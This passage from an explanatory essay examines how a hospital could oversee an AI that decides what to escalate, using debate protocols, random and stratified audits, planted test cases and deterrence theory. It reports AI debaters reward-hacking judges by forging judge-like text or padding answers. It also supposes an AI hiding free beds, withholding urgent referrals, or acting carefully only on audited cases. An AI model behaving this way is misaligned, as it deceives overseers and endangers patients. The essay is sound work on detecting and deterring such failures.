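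The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. Those judges started below 50 percent, so their score would have risen by about 9 points even if the debate had only confused them into guessing at random. The final 57.6 percent is also far below the 88 percent that Khan and colleagues reported.

Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues counted the votes of small groups after a debate, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Letting groups discuss the debate before giving final answers did not raise accuracy further. The hospital could have three managers vote separately on important matters, though with more than two options, majorities might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

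Using another AI as the judge is riskier. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

Human judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. These devices moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not its suspect was guilty. Liu and colleagues used only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may mislead people less.

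The central claim about lying may also fail when the judge knows little. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested an AI with no opponent and found that true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead. An opponent could restore some of truth's advantage, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest not all of it.

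None of these experiments trained their debaters to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judging whether its answers were correct. Without a critic, the AI learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting text made to look as if the judge had written it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell.

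Training it alongside a critic raised the peak to 74.7 percent and kept accuracy from collapsing. Rewarding it directly for correct answers gave 77.3 percent, which is roughly the most that debate could have achieved here. But the critic soon began winning almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think AIs trained by debate will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

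### Arguments too large to check

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so large that nobody can find the flaw in it. Suppose the hospital's AI supports its discharge plan with 1,000 smaller claims about drugs, test results and past patients. One of them is false, but finding it would take more computing than either AI has. The rival can detect that the conclusion is wrong, but under the original rules it must name the false claim. If it guesses, it will probably pick a true one and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it appeared in practical trials of debate.

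One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is to design the debate so that an honest AI can win with limited computation. But the debaters then have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, so debate loses much of its speed.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debaters' roles. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it disputes and says whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim.

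In the hospital example, the rival could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9 percent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 37 percent. To defend its plan, the AI must show that one of these probabilities is clearly wrong. If the AI has hidden the flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself, it can't do this, and the rival wins without finding the false claim.

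An honest AI with the same 1,000-part argument would lose as well, since the difference between 99.9 and 100 percent on any one claim is too small to win on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and guarantee that honest provers can win only for stable arguments, meaning those that small changes in these probabilities cannot overturn. Defining stability proved difficult, and an earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the researchers found and corrected.

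The protocol also protects the judge only on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question. In its protocol, one AI splits its claim into parts, and the other may either choose a part to dispute or show that the argument depends too heavily on individual parts.

Suppose a treatment is safe if most of 99 studies support it, and the AI says that 66 do. If the treatment is not safe, at most 49 studies support it, so the AI has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A rival that checks ten of the 66 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding a misreported study. If the AI instead says that 50 studies support the treatment, a single misreported study could reverse the conclusion, and the rival might have to check all 50 to find it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the AI loses for relying on an argument this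 delicate.

They also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and taking the answers. These results all assume an idealised judge who answers small questions correctly, so they offer no protection against the jargon and padding that misled some of Liu and colleagues' judges.

### Who sets the question?

In all of these studies, somebody outside the debate chose the question. Michael et al. and Khan et al. took each question and both answers from a reading test, and Carro et al. wrote the pairs of statements themselves. Liu et al. chose which innocent suspect would compete with the culprit in each detective story. Elasky et al. set the problem but let an AI write its own solution. The theorems also start from a given question.

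Whoever sets the question therefore still controls the agenda, however well the debate goes. If the hospital's AI asks whether to discharge eleven patients or cancel Thursday's hip replacements, two excellent debaters can help the manager choose the better option, but an AI that brought up the fourteen beds at the sister hospital would be arguing for neither. *The Oversight Game* (2025) makes a related distinction between how to oversee an AI and when to do so, and treats debate as an answer only to the first question. Debate also doesn't help with the forty downgraded heart referrals, which are never debated.

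A poor menu limits how much debate can help. Suppose the AI leaves the best option off the menu in 20 percent of matters, and a manager without help picks the best listed option 60 percent of the time. She ends up with the best option overall in 48 percent of matters. If debate raises her accuracy to 88 percent, she gets it in 70 percent. Even with perfect judgment, she would get it in only 80 percent. Halving the omissions while her accuracy stays at 88 percent would bring her to 79 percent, close to what perfect judgment would achieve with the original menus.

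The 2018 proposal was more open than most of the experiments that followed because each AI proposed its own answer. If the manager asks, "How should we find eleven beds for Thursday?", either AI can win the debate by suggesting the sister hospital.

But the rules discourage an AI from proposing a better option partway through a debate. In the holiday example, Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, even if Hawaii is the best choice. Irving and colleagues had a good reason for this rule, since fixed positions keep debates short and make lies harder to maintain. But it is a serious drawback for a manager who wants the best plan, because it punishes an AI for finding a better one.

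### A debate that can add options

A hospital could adapt debate to produce options as well as compare them. One such protocol has four steps:

1. Each AI submits a sealed proposal, without seeing the other's.
2. Each AI criticises the other's proposal and names any better option that both have missed.
3. Each AI may revise its proposal once, listing every change and the reason for it.
4. The manager chooses one of the revised proposals, "none of these" or "wrong question".

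The ward will be full on Thursday, so the manager asks both AIs how to find eleven beds. The hospital's AI proposes sending eleven patients home a day early, and the rival AI proposes cancelling the hip replacements. Each proposal fits on one page and links every fact to a record.

In the second step, the hospital's AI points out that two of the surgical patients have already had their operations postponed. The rival replies that two of the eleven patients live alone and have no help at home until Friday. While looking for a flaw in the claim that the discharges are necessary, the rival also finds the fourteen free beds. The beds undermine the rival's own plan too, so the hospital needs to reward whichever AI first names an option that the manager eventually uses.

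The hospital's AI then reports that ambulances can move only eight patients before Thursday. It revises its plan to eight transfers and early discharge for the three patients at lowest risk. The rival proposes eight transfers and three postponed operations. The manager phones the sister hospital and the ambulance desk to confirm both facts. She now has to choose between discharging three patients early and postponing three operations, a much smaller choice than she started with.

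She could still answer "none of these", though that helps little if it leaves the ward with no plan. She might choose "wrong question" if she notices that the ward fills every Thursday because the surgeons schedule all the hip replacements for the same day. The matter would then go to whoever draws up the operating schedule.

The AIs could argue for these two answers, but they shouldn't be rewarded every time the manager agrees. Kenton and colleagues found that their AI sometimes declared a mathematics problem flawed instead of solving it. Irving and colleagues saw a similar danger in letting debaters admit ignorance, so they required debaters to show that their ignorance was justified. An AI that says the manager is asking the wrong question should likewise have to suggest a better one.

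Revision also has a drawback, because a liar can gain a lot by changing its story, as the pixel experiment shows. Allowing only one revision, with every change listed, limits this, but an AI may still hold back its best idea until it has seen the other's.

The protocol also takes staff time. If one debate took as long as reading ten files, twenty debates a week would use all the time the staff have for reading 200 extra files. The hospital would have to reserve debate for the few matters where a missing option could do serious harm.

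### Which steps have evidence behind them?

Criticism has the most support, from tests with both human and AI judges. But in those tests, the judges decided whether an answer was right, and the researchers did not count how many new options the criticism produced.

Studies of human groups come closer to that. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, found that groups of business students made better recommendations when they had a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to attack the group's plan, than when they sought consensus. The groups that sought consensus were happier with their decisions, so a hospital should not judge the protocol by how much managers like it.

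The effect may depend on whether the critic really disagrees. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. It is unclear what real disagreement would mean for an AI. But in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a critic told to confirm correct solutions attacked them anyway, because its reward depended on winning. A rival with different rewards or evidence may therefore be a better critic than a copy of the hospital's AI instructed to object.

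The evidence for sealed proposals is indirect. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time, partly because earlier work had found that judges favour whoever speaks second, but assigned the answers in advance. None of the experiments above compared how many useful options sealed and open proposals produced.

These studies do not test whether revising answers helps. The finding that rebuttals add little does not rule out a benefit from revision, because a revision can replace an answer that a rebuttal would only defend.

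The manager's final choice has only a distant parallel in the research. In preliminary trials, Kenton and colleagues let debates end in a draw, and the AI learned no better than it had without a critic. When they instead showed the judge two solutions side by side, without a debate, the AI learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The judges were AIs handing out training rewards, so these results are weak evidence about a manager making one decision. They do suggest that the hospital should be careful about retraining its AIs on her choices.

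## What can a random sample of unescalated decisions show?

Rival proposers and debates can improve only the decisions that reach the staff. To find the forty downgraded heart referrals, someone has to open files that the AI never escalated. If the staff have time to read 200 of these files and pick them at random, they can estimate how often the AI makes a decision it should have escalated, but they will usually miss rare mistakes.

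### Why the escalated files can't show the miss rate

Suppose the staff find that 95 of this week's 100 escalated decisions needed their attention. The AI may have failed to escalate 20 other decisions that needed their attention just as much, or it may have failed to escalate 2,000, and the 100 files would look the same in either case.

This is an example of the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues described in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. A researcher testing a computer's predictions therefore has outcomes only for people whom judges chose to release, who are not a random sample of defendants. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the same decision system that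 people want to improve.

Reading more escalated files doesn't help. After a year the staff will have read 5,200, but the AI will have chosen them all. The staff also can't rely on reweighting, the method pollsters use when they reach too few young people and count each one more heavily. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels. If the AI never escalates patients from the edge of the network's area, for example, the staff have no such cases to count more heavily.

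A doctor at the hospital can open an unescalated referral and judge whether the patient could wait, whereas the bail researchers could not observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court.

### Letting chance choose the files

If the AI suggested which of its decisions to audit, it would control the audit's agenda too. Staff who choose for themselves tend to look where they already expect trouble. A random draw gives every unescalated decision the same chance of being read, about 1 in 100. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human audits as the default for AI agents when there is a budget for them, because their validity follows from a design the evaluator controls. It considers a panel of AI judges as an alternative, which needs no human labels but works only if a statistical model is right.

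The sample has to come from a complete list. An AI could leave decisions out of its log, and the log might also omit cases where the AI did nothing and a patient stayed on a waiting list as a result. The hospital could avoid this by randomly sampling patients from its own admission and referral systems, then checking what the AI did or failed to do for each one.

The hospital also has to draw the sample after the decisions are made, using a random number generator that the AI can neither read nor influence. Otherwise, the AI could take care with the 200 cases that people will read and neglect the rest. The hospital should save a copy of each file at the time of the decision so that the AI can't edit it afterwards. Reviewers need the original records as well as the AI's summary, because a summary that leaves out fourteen free beds may look sensible.

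Reviewers should not be able to skip a file because it looks dull. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question AI researchers about work their AIs have done. Under a similar rule in that paper, the auditors may drop a case they picked themselves but must go through with any case that policy requires them to draw at random.

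### What 200 files a week can show

Suppose 20 of the 19,900 decisions are bad, meaning that the staff should have seen them. Each has about a 1 percent chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all 20 is 0.99 to the 20th power, or 82 percent, and the chance that it includes at least one is 18 percent. Reviewers may also read a bad decision without recognising it, especially if the AI understands the case better than they do.

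| Chance of finding at least one bad decision | One week | Ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recognise every bad decision they read | 18% | 87% |
| Reviewers recognise half | 10% | 63% |

These figures assume that the AI goes on making 20 bad decisions a week and doesn't change its behaviour because of the audits.

A week in which the staff find nothing wrong is weak evidence that the AI is working well. If a random sample of n files contains no bad decisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 200 files, the limit is 1.5 percent, or about 300 decisions a week, three times as many as the AI escalates. At that rate, the staff would draw a sample with no bad decisions about 5 percent of the time. If they recognise only half of the bad decisions, the limit doubles to about 600.

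Ten clean weeks in a row lower the limit to 0.15 percent, or about 30 decisions a week, if the reviewers recognise everything and nothing else has changed.

Even when the staff do find bad decisions, the estimate is still rough. If they find two in a sample of 200, the estimated miss rate is 1 percent, or 199 decisions a week, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 24 to 710 decisions a week.

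Random samples are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of research projects would fail their audit, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. At a failure rate of 5 percent, the same chance takes 90 audits. At the hospital's rate of 20 in 19,900, it would take about 4,600 files, or 23 weeks of reading. For rare failures, Bodkin and colleagues recommend adding audits of work that shows signs of trouble.

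The staff have a 33 percent chance of drawing at least one of the forty heart referrals in the week the AI downgrades them. One may be enough, since a reviewer who sees it can search for every other heart referral the AI moved that week.

### How lawyers check the documents they discard

Lawyers face a similar problem when a lawsuit requires a company to hand over relevant documents from a collection of millions. They use software to discard most of the collection, then read a random sample of what it discarded. This is called an elusion test, and elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. It corresponds to the hospital AI's miss rate.

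A federal court in Illinois considered the test in its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018). The city of Rockford and another plaintiff were suing the drug company Mallinckrodt over the price of a medicine for infant seizures. Both sides had agreed to search by keyword, but the plaintiffs also wanted a random sample of the documents that the search did not return, with 95 percent confidence and a 2 percent margin of error. That takes about 2,400 documents by the usual formula, even if the search left out millions. Mallinckrodt objected to the cost. The court found that the company had given no evidence of the burden and that the sample was reasonable and proportionate.

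The test checks only what the software discarded, so it misses errors in the documents lawyers read. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of electronic-evidence specialists, gives a hypothetical example. Lawyers read a million documents and mark 250,000 as relevant, while the software discards another 4 million unread. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the discarded documents are relevant, so the lawyers seem to have found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76 percent. But suppose a tenth of the documents they marked relevant are not, and 300,000 of those they marked irrelevant are. Then they have found only 225,000 of 605,000, or 37 percent.

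Those error rates are invented, and the article's writer advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But the article also cites a real review from 2026. The elusion test suggested that this review had found 100 percent of the relevant documents, while an expert who read a random sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64 percent. The estimates differed mainly because the elusion test could not detect relevant documents that human reviewers had wrongly rejected.

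The hospital's staff can make the same kind of mistake by approving a bad proposal that the AI did escalate, and an audit of the unescalated decisions would never reveal it. In an American antitrust case about chicken prices, an expert reviewed a mix of 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had read, without knowing which was which, according to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost In re Broiler Chicken*. To catch these mistakes, the hospital could similarly mix 20 decisions that staff have already made into each week's audit. Hiding where each file came from should also make reviewers less likely to assume that everything is fine.

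### Adding targeted checks

A stratified sample divides the decisions into groups and draws at random from each, so the staff can review a larger share of the decisions where mistakes would matter most. Suppose the AI downgrades 400 urgent referrals a week, including the 40 heart referrals. The staff could read 50 of the 400 and use their other 150 readings for the remaining 19,500 decisions. The chance of drawing at least one of the 40 heart referrals would rise from 33 percent to over 99 percent, and the staff would draw five on average. But the chance of finding at least one of 20 bad decisions elsewhere would fall from 18 to 14 percent.

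The staff would then have to weight their results. Each of the 50 referrals stands for 8 referrals, and each of the other files stands for 130 files. If the staff find five bad decisions among the 50 and none elsewhere, the estimate is 5 × 8, or 40. If they ignored the weights, they would estimate 5 in 200, or about 500 bad decisions across the hospital network. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) warns of the same mistake in a model where a judge reviews every answer that an AI auditor flags but only a random share of the rest.

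The groups should be based on facts that the AI doesn't control. For example, the hospital could identify downgrades by comparing the referring doctor's original letter with the patient's current place on the list.

The United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long combined random and targeted audits, as *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes. Each year the IRS examines a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns almost line by line to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. A larger programme audits suspicious returns to recover money. The IRS trains one of its main targeting systems on the random audits, not on the results of earlier targeted ones. A hospital that adjusted its escalation rule using only escalated cases would lack this safeguard and could keep missing the same kinds of cases.

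Henderson and colleagues tested whether one programme could do both jobs, using records of random audits from 2006 to 2014. In their simulation, different methods each chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

| How the simulation chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias in estimated underpayment | Scatter of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% |
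| Mostly highest predicted, some at random | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| By chance, with better odds for suspicious returns | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Targeting alone recovered the most money but gave a badly biased estimate. Replacing about a tenth of the targeted audits with random ones removed more than half of that bias and cost little revenue. The method in the last row almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied twice as much as those from a purely random sample, so any single estimate could be far off.

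Random audits are also unpopular, because they burden honest taxpayers. In the simulation, 53 percent of random audits changed the tax owed by less than $200. Henderson and colleagues report pressure on the IRS to cut its random programme. The hospital's audits would be harder to defend, because with 20 bad decisions among 19,900, staff reading 200 files a week would find nothing wrong in four weeks out of five.

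### Checking AI agents

Targeted searches can find an AI's misbehaviour much faster than random ones. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that groups similar actions by AI agents and looks for kinds that are more common in one set of agents than in others. In one test, where 1.1 percent of the actions were misbehaviour, the tool's fourth suggestion was a case of it, while a random search took 91 tries to find one. A simpler version looking only for variety did worse than chance in two of three tests, so even a plausible targeting method needs testing against a random draw.

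The hospital could use such a tool to compare the AI's decisions this month with last month's, which might reveal a sudden rise in downgraded heart referrals. The tool would be less likely to detect a problem that had been there all along. It also can't replace random audits for estimating the miss rate, because it is designed to pick unusual cases.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*. Each AI decision comes with a confidence score. Reviewers read every decision that scores below a threshold and a random share of the rest. If they find an error in the random share, the threshold rises and they read more. If they find an error in a decision below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly.

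Suppose the hospital randomly checks 1 percent of unescalated decisions and wants at most 10 percent of the AI's errors to escape review. An error found by a random check then raises the threshold 890 times as far as an error found below the threshold lowers it, because the randomly found error represents about a hundred errors, nearly all of them unread, and the target allows only one unread error for every nine that reviewers catch.

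Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape review approaches the target as errors accumulate, no matter how the confidence scores are produced and even if the AI adapts to past audits. So an AI could not evade this check for long by claiming high confidence in bad decisions. In experiments on tasks such as screening harmful requests to language models, the method met its targets with far fewer audits than the alternatives.

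But meeting the guarantee can require a lot of reading. If the confidence scores were worthless, the hospital could meet a 10 percent target only by reading about 90 percent of its decisions, and it has time for 1.5 percent. The guarantee is also weak when errors are rare. With a 1 percent random share, its margin is at least 100 divided by the number of errors so far. At 20 errors a week, the margin would take almost a year to fall to 10 percentage points. The proof also assumes that reviewers correct every error they read.

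A second AI can make a random sample more informative without the staff having to trust it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* describes a method in which an AI judges every case and random human audits then correct its total. Suppose a second AI marks 300 of the 19,900 decisions as bad, including three of the 200 that the staff read. The staff find only two bad decisions in those 200, so the AI's count for the sample is one too high. Each sampled decision represents about 100 decisions, so the corrected estimate is 300 minus 100, or 200. The estimate is right on average even if the second AI judges badly, as long as each decision's chance of being audited is known and fixed beforehand. Better judgements from the second AI make the estimate more precise.

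### Planted cases

A random sample can't show how many bad decisions the reviewers read without recognising. The hospital can measure this by mixing in files it already knows are bad. Suppose it plants ten a week for ten weeks, and the reviewers spot 50 of the 100. Their recognition rate is then about 50 percent, with a range of roughly 40 to 60. If they also find five bad decisions among the 1,900 real files they read, the apparent miss rate is 0.26 percent. Dividing by the recognition rate gives a corrected rate of 0.53 percent, or about 105 bad decisions a week.

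Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert. Anthropic's paid testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on, and reviewers who read hundreds of harmless files may lose concentration in the same way.

The hospital can also test the AI with fictional referrals for patients who clearly need a doctor's attention. If it submits 50 and the AI escalates 45, the AI has failed to escalate 10 percent. A random sample could take years to yield 50 real cases like these. The hospital would have to withdraw the fictional patients before they took a real bed or appointment.

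Bodkin and colleagues describe a tougher test, proposed by Chan and colleagues, called oversight red-teaming. An organisation tells an AI to subvert the organisation's work, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether the usual oversight catches it. The hospital could tell a copy of its AI to conceal free beds in 20 simulated plans and count the plans in which reviewers notice the concealment.

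These tests cover only the failures that somebody thought to plant, and an AI that recognises that a patient is fictional may handle the case with unusual care. Random audits of real decisions avoid both problems, so reviewers should spend only a small part of their reading time on planted cases.

### When sampling is enough

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, has suggested using random checks to guide the decisions that nobody reviews. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, an AI that needs human feedback first flips a biased coin. If it comes up heads, perhaps 0.001 percent of the time, the AI asks a person. Either way, the AI predicts what the person would say if asked and takes that prediction into account.

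If the hospital's AI consulted someone on 0.001 percent of its decisions, it would do so about once every five weeks. At 1 percent, it would do so 200 times a week, which the staff could manage. Because each answer can arrive long after the decision, a doctor could spend an hour on one referral, or a committee could discuss it. The AI might then learn that cardiologists object to downgrading certain patients, and stop downgrading them even when it doesn't consult anyone.

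The AI still has to predict the doctors' views well and act on its predictions. Christiano concedes that all oversight requires the system to "go along with it". In his proposal, the person also receives "relevant context". If a hospital let the AI write that context, the AI would regain some control over the agenda.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when checking and correcting an AI over time would be enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the AI's average behaviour over a long period matters. The AI can then make mistakes while people collect data and retrain it, as long as it can't do anything irreversible first.

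His formal version compares the AI with one that shares its overseers' aims. The AI's total shortfall should be at most about ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the delay before the AI can learn from a decision, and T is the number of decisions. If T quadruples, the limit on the total shortfall only doubles, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision halves. Halving the delay halves both limits. But if one decision can be ruinous, ρ is so large that the limits offer no protection.

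Many of the hospital's decisions about beds and discharge times probably meet this condition. Decisions about heart referrals do not, because one wrong downgrade could kill a patient before anyone reads the file. The hospital should therefore have a person check every heart referral before the AI can downgrade it. That would take 40 of the week's 200 readings and leave 160 for the random sample.

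Low-stakes decisions can still add up to serious harm. Christiano warns that a situation could get worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. In the hospital, an AI that discharges everyone 72 minutes too early may never produce a file that looks wrong. A random sample can reveal the error if doctors write down the right discharge time before they see the AI's. If the gap between the two times typically varies by about three hours either way from patient to patient, the average gap over 200 discharges is accurate to within about 25 minutes, so a 72-minute bias would be clear.

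## Do random audits change what is escalated?

Reading the 200 files each week lets the staff measure how often the AI withholds a decision they should have seen. It may also lead the AI to withhold fewer of these decisions, if the risk of discovery outweighs what it gains by withholding them.

### When does an audit deter?

The AI's expected loss from keeping a matter back is the chance that someone audits the decision, times the chance that the reviewer sees it is bad (the recognition rate), times the penalty. Keeping it back stops paying when

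audit probability × recognition rate × penalty > gain.

Suppose the hospital scores its AI partly on how short it keeps the list of urgent referrals, so that each referral it wrongly moves to "routine" earns it 1 point. The staff audit about 1 percent of unescalated decisions. If they recognise every bad decision they read, the penalty for each one they catch has to exceed 100 points to outweigh the gain, or 1,000 points if they recognise only 10 percent.

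Raising the penalty doesn't require the staff to read more files, but it makes the AI lose more points when reviewers wrongly condemn a sound decision. If reviewers do this in 2 percent of the files they read, they will make about four false findings a week. At 100 points each, the AI loses 400 points, ten times what it gains from downgrading the forty heart referrals. It can reduce that loss only by escalating more cases, whether or not the staff need to see them.

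### Why the audit plan should be random

Game theorists call this an inspection game. An inspector has too little time to check everything, and the other player would break the rules if it knew nobody would look. If the staff read heart referrals only in odd-numbered weeks, an AI that worked out the pattern could downgrade patients in even-numbered weeks.

No pair of fixed choices by the staff and the AI is stable. If the staff never audit, the AI withholds matters it should escalate, which makes auditing worthwhile. If they audit everything, the AI escalates properly and the staff find nothing, so they would rather spend their time elsewhere.

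The stable outcome is for the AI and the staff both to act at random. Suppose the AI gains 1 point by keeping a matter back and loses 50 if caught, and reviewers recognise half of the bad decisions they audit. The AI is then indifferent between keeping a matter back and escalating it when the staff audit 4 percent of decisions, because 0.04 × 0.5 × 50 = 1. The staff are indifferent about auditing when an audit's expected benefit equals the time it takes. If reading a file takes 10 minutes and catching a bad decision is worth 1,000 minutes of staff time, that happens when 2 percent of the decisions are bad, because 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10.

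Doubling the penalty lets the staff halve their auditing but doesn't change that 2 percent. The hospital does better if it commits in advance to an audit rate slightly above 4 percent, because the AI then always loses by keeping something back. This is hard to sustain, because the staff have to keep reading after months in which they find nothing.

The odds of an audit don't have to be equal for every file. Suppose the AI gains 5 points from each wrong decision among its 400 weekly downgrades of urgent referrals and 1 point from each wrong decision among the other 19,500 files, and reviewers recognise every wrong decision they read. With equal odds, the penalty has to be about 500 points to deter both kinds. If the staff instead read 19 downgrades and 181 other files, a penalty of 108 points is enough.

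### Does the threat work on people?

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money. Before construction began, he chose areas at random and told the villages there that the central audit agency would certainly inspect their projects. Elsewhere the chance of an audit was about 4 percent. After the roads were built, his engineers dug samples from them, priced the materials and asked about wages, then compared their cost estimates with what each village claimed to have spent.

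In the villages without the audit threat, 27.7 percent of the spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in the villages that expected an audit. That difference is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, but it becomes significant when the figures include smaller works such as culverts.

The auditors visited some villages during construction and the rest only after the engineers had taken their measurements. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups, which suggests that the threat of an audit, rather than corrections by the auditors, reduced the losses.

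Almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for even when villages were certain to be audited. The deterrence condition helps to explain this, because the audit probability was 1 but the other two factors were small. Auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but these were mostly faulty procedures and paperwork that would not prove theft in court. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. Officials had more to fear from auditors reading the findings aloud at a village meeting, especially near an election. Olken estimates that the audit threat would cut missing spending to about 6 percent in villages where the head faced re-election within two years.

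Municipalities in Brazil are much less certain to be audited. Since 2003, the country's comptroller has picked municipalities by public lottery, usually 60 at a time, and sent teams to inspect a random selection of their federally funded projects. Because the lottery picked some municipalities more than once, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare those audited before with those facing their first audit. They found about 8 percent less corruption in the previously audited municipalities.

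Both groups had the same chance of being picked, so a mayor who knew the odds would have had little reason to react to an earlier audit. Avis and colleagues think mayors were unsure how likely future audits were and learned from their own and other people's experience. Where local media could spread the news, an audit of one more neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5 percent.

An earlier audit also made later legal action 20 percent more likely. Using a model fitted to the data, Avis and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the fall in corruption to the legal costs that mayors expected. The model predicts that raising those costs by 10 percent would cut corruption by 9.8 percent. Raising the audit probability by 10 percent would cut it by 14.6 percent among first-term mayors and 9.3 percent among second-term mayors. These predictions come from simulations, but they agree with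 the deterrence condition that both legal costs and audit probability matter.

The audits did not measurably reduce mismanagement, which is distinct from corruption. The threat of punishment can discourage a mayor from stealing, but it doesn't make him better at running a clinic. By the same reasoning, a penalty alone would not help an AI that underestimates the risk to patients at the edge of the network, because it needs better data.

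### What people do instead

Olken's auditors checked accounts and construction but not who got the jobs. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely. These are large changes, since on average 30 percent of households had such work. Relatives may have been more reliable workers, but Olken found some signs of favouritism, such as officials' relatives being more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

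In Chile, audits discouraged public bodies from buying through open auctions, which the government was trying to promote. The bodies could instead contract directly with a supplier they chose. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, studied a secret score that the comptroller used in 2011 and 2012 to help decide whom to audit. Bodies just above a cutoff were about 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than otherwise similar bodies just below it.

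Bodies above the cutoff had a share of spending through auctions that was 6.9 to 8.9 percentage points lower, and a share through direct contracts that was 6.1 to 7.7 points higher. Officials justified over half of this increase as an "emergency", the justification most open to overuse. Being audited probably has a larger effect than these figures show, because many bodies above the cutoff were not audited and some below it were, but the data are too weak to estimate how much larger.

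The cause seems to have been the auditors' checklist, which had 53 checks for auctions and only 4 to 7 for direct contracts. Among 105 contracts for which the comptroller recorded its checks, auctions received more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts and had twice as many detected infractions. Officials who learned this from an audit had a reason to avoid auctions, even if they had done nothing corrupt.

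The hospital could easily make the same mistake. An escalated case comes with a long file of options, risk estimates and reasons, while a routine decision may leave a single line in a log. Suppose reviewers check 50 items in an escalated file and 5 in a routine one, and the AI gets 1 percent of items wrong. They will find an average of 0.5 errors per escalated file and 0.05 per routine one. If the hospital then trains the AI to reduce errors per file, the AI will learn to escalate less.

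Gerardino and colleagues suggest several ways to restore the balance, such as checking only some steps of the longer procedure, auditing the shorter one more often, or punishing its misuse more heavily. They also suggest looking harder at the justification for using the shorter procedure. For the hospital, that would mean asking in every audit why the AI didn't escalate the case.

### Patrols and fire alarms

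The staff can rely on others to find some bad decisions. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the United States Congress to oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights they need to challenge an agency, then responds to their complaints.

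McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms because other people do the watching and the complaints concern things that voters care about. They concluded that agencies are more accountable than the small number of patrols suggests. In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a course at MIT, Magazinnik presents the political scientist Rachel Potter's objection that agencies adapt to the procedures Congress creates and can use their own rule-making to get what they want.

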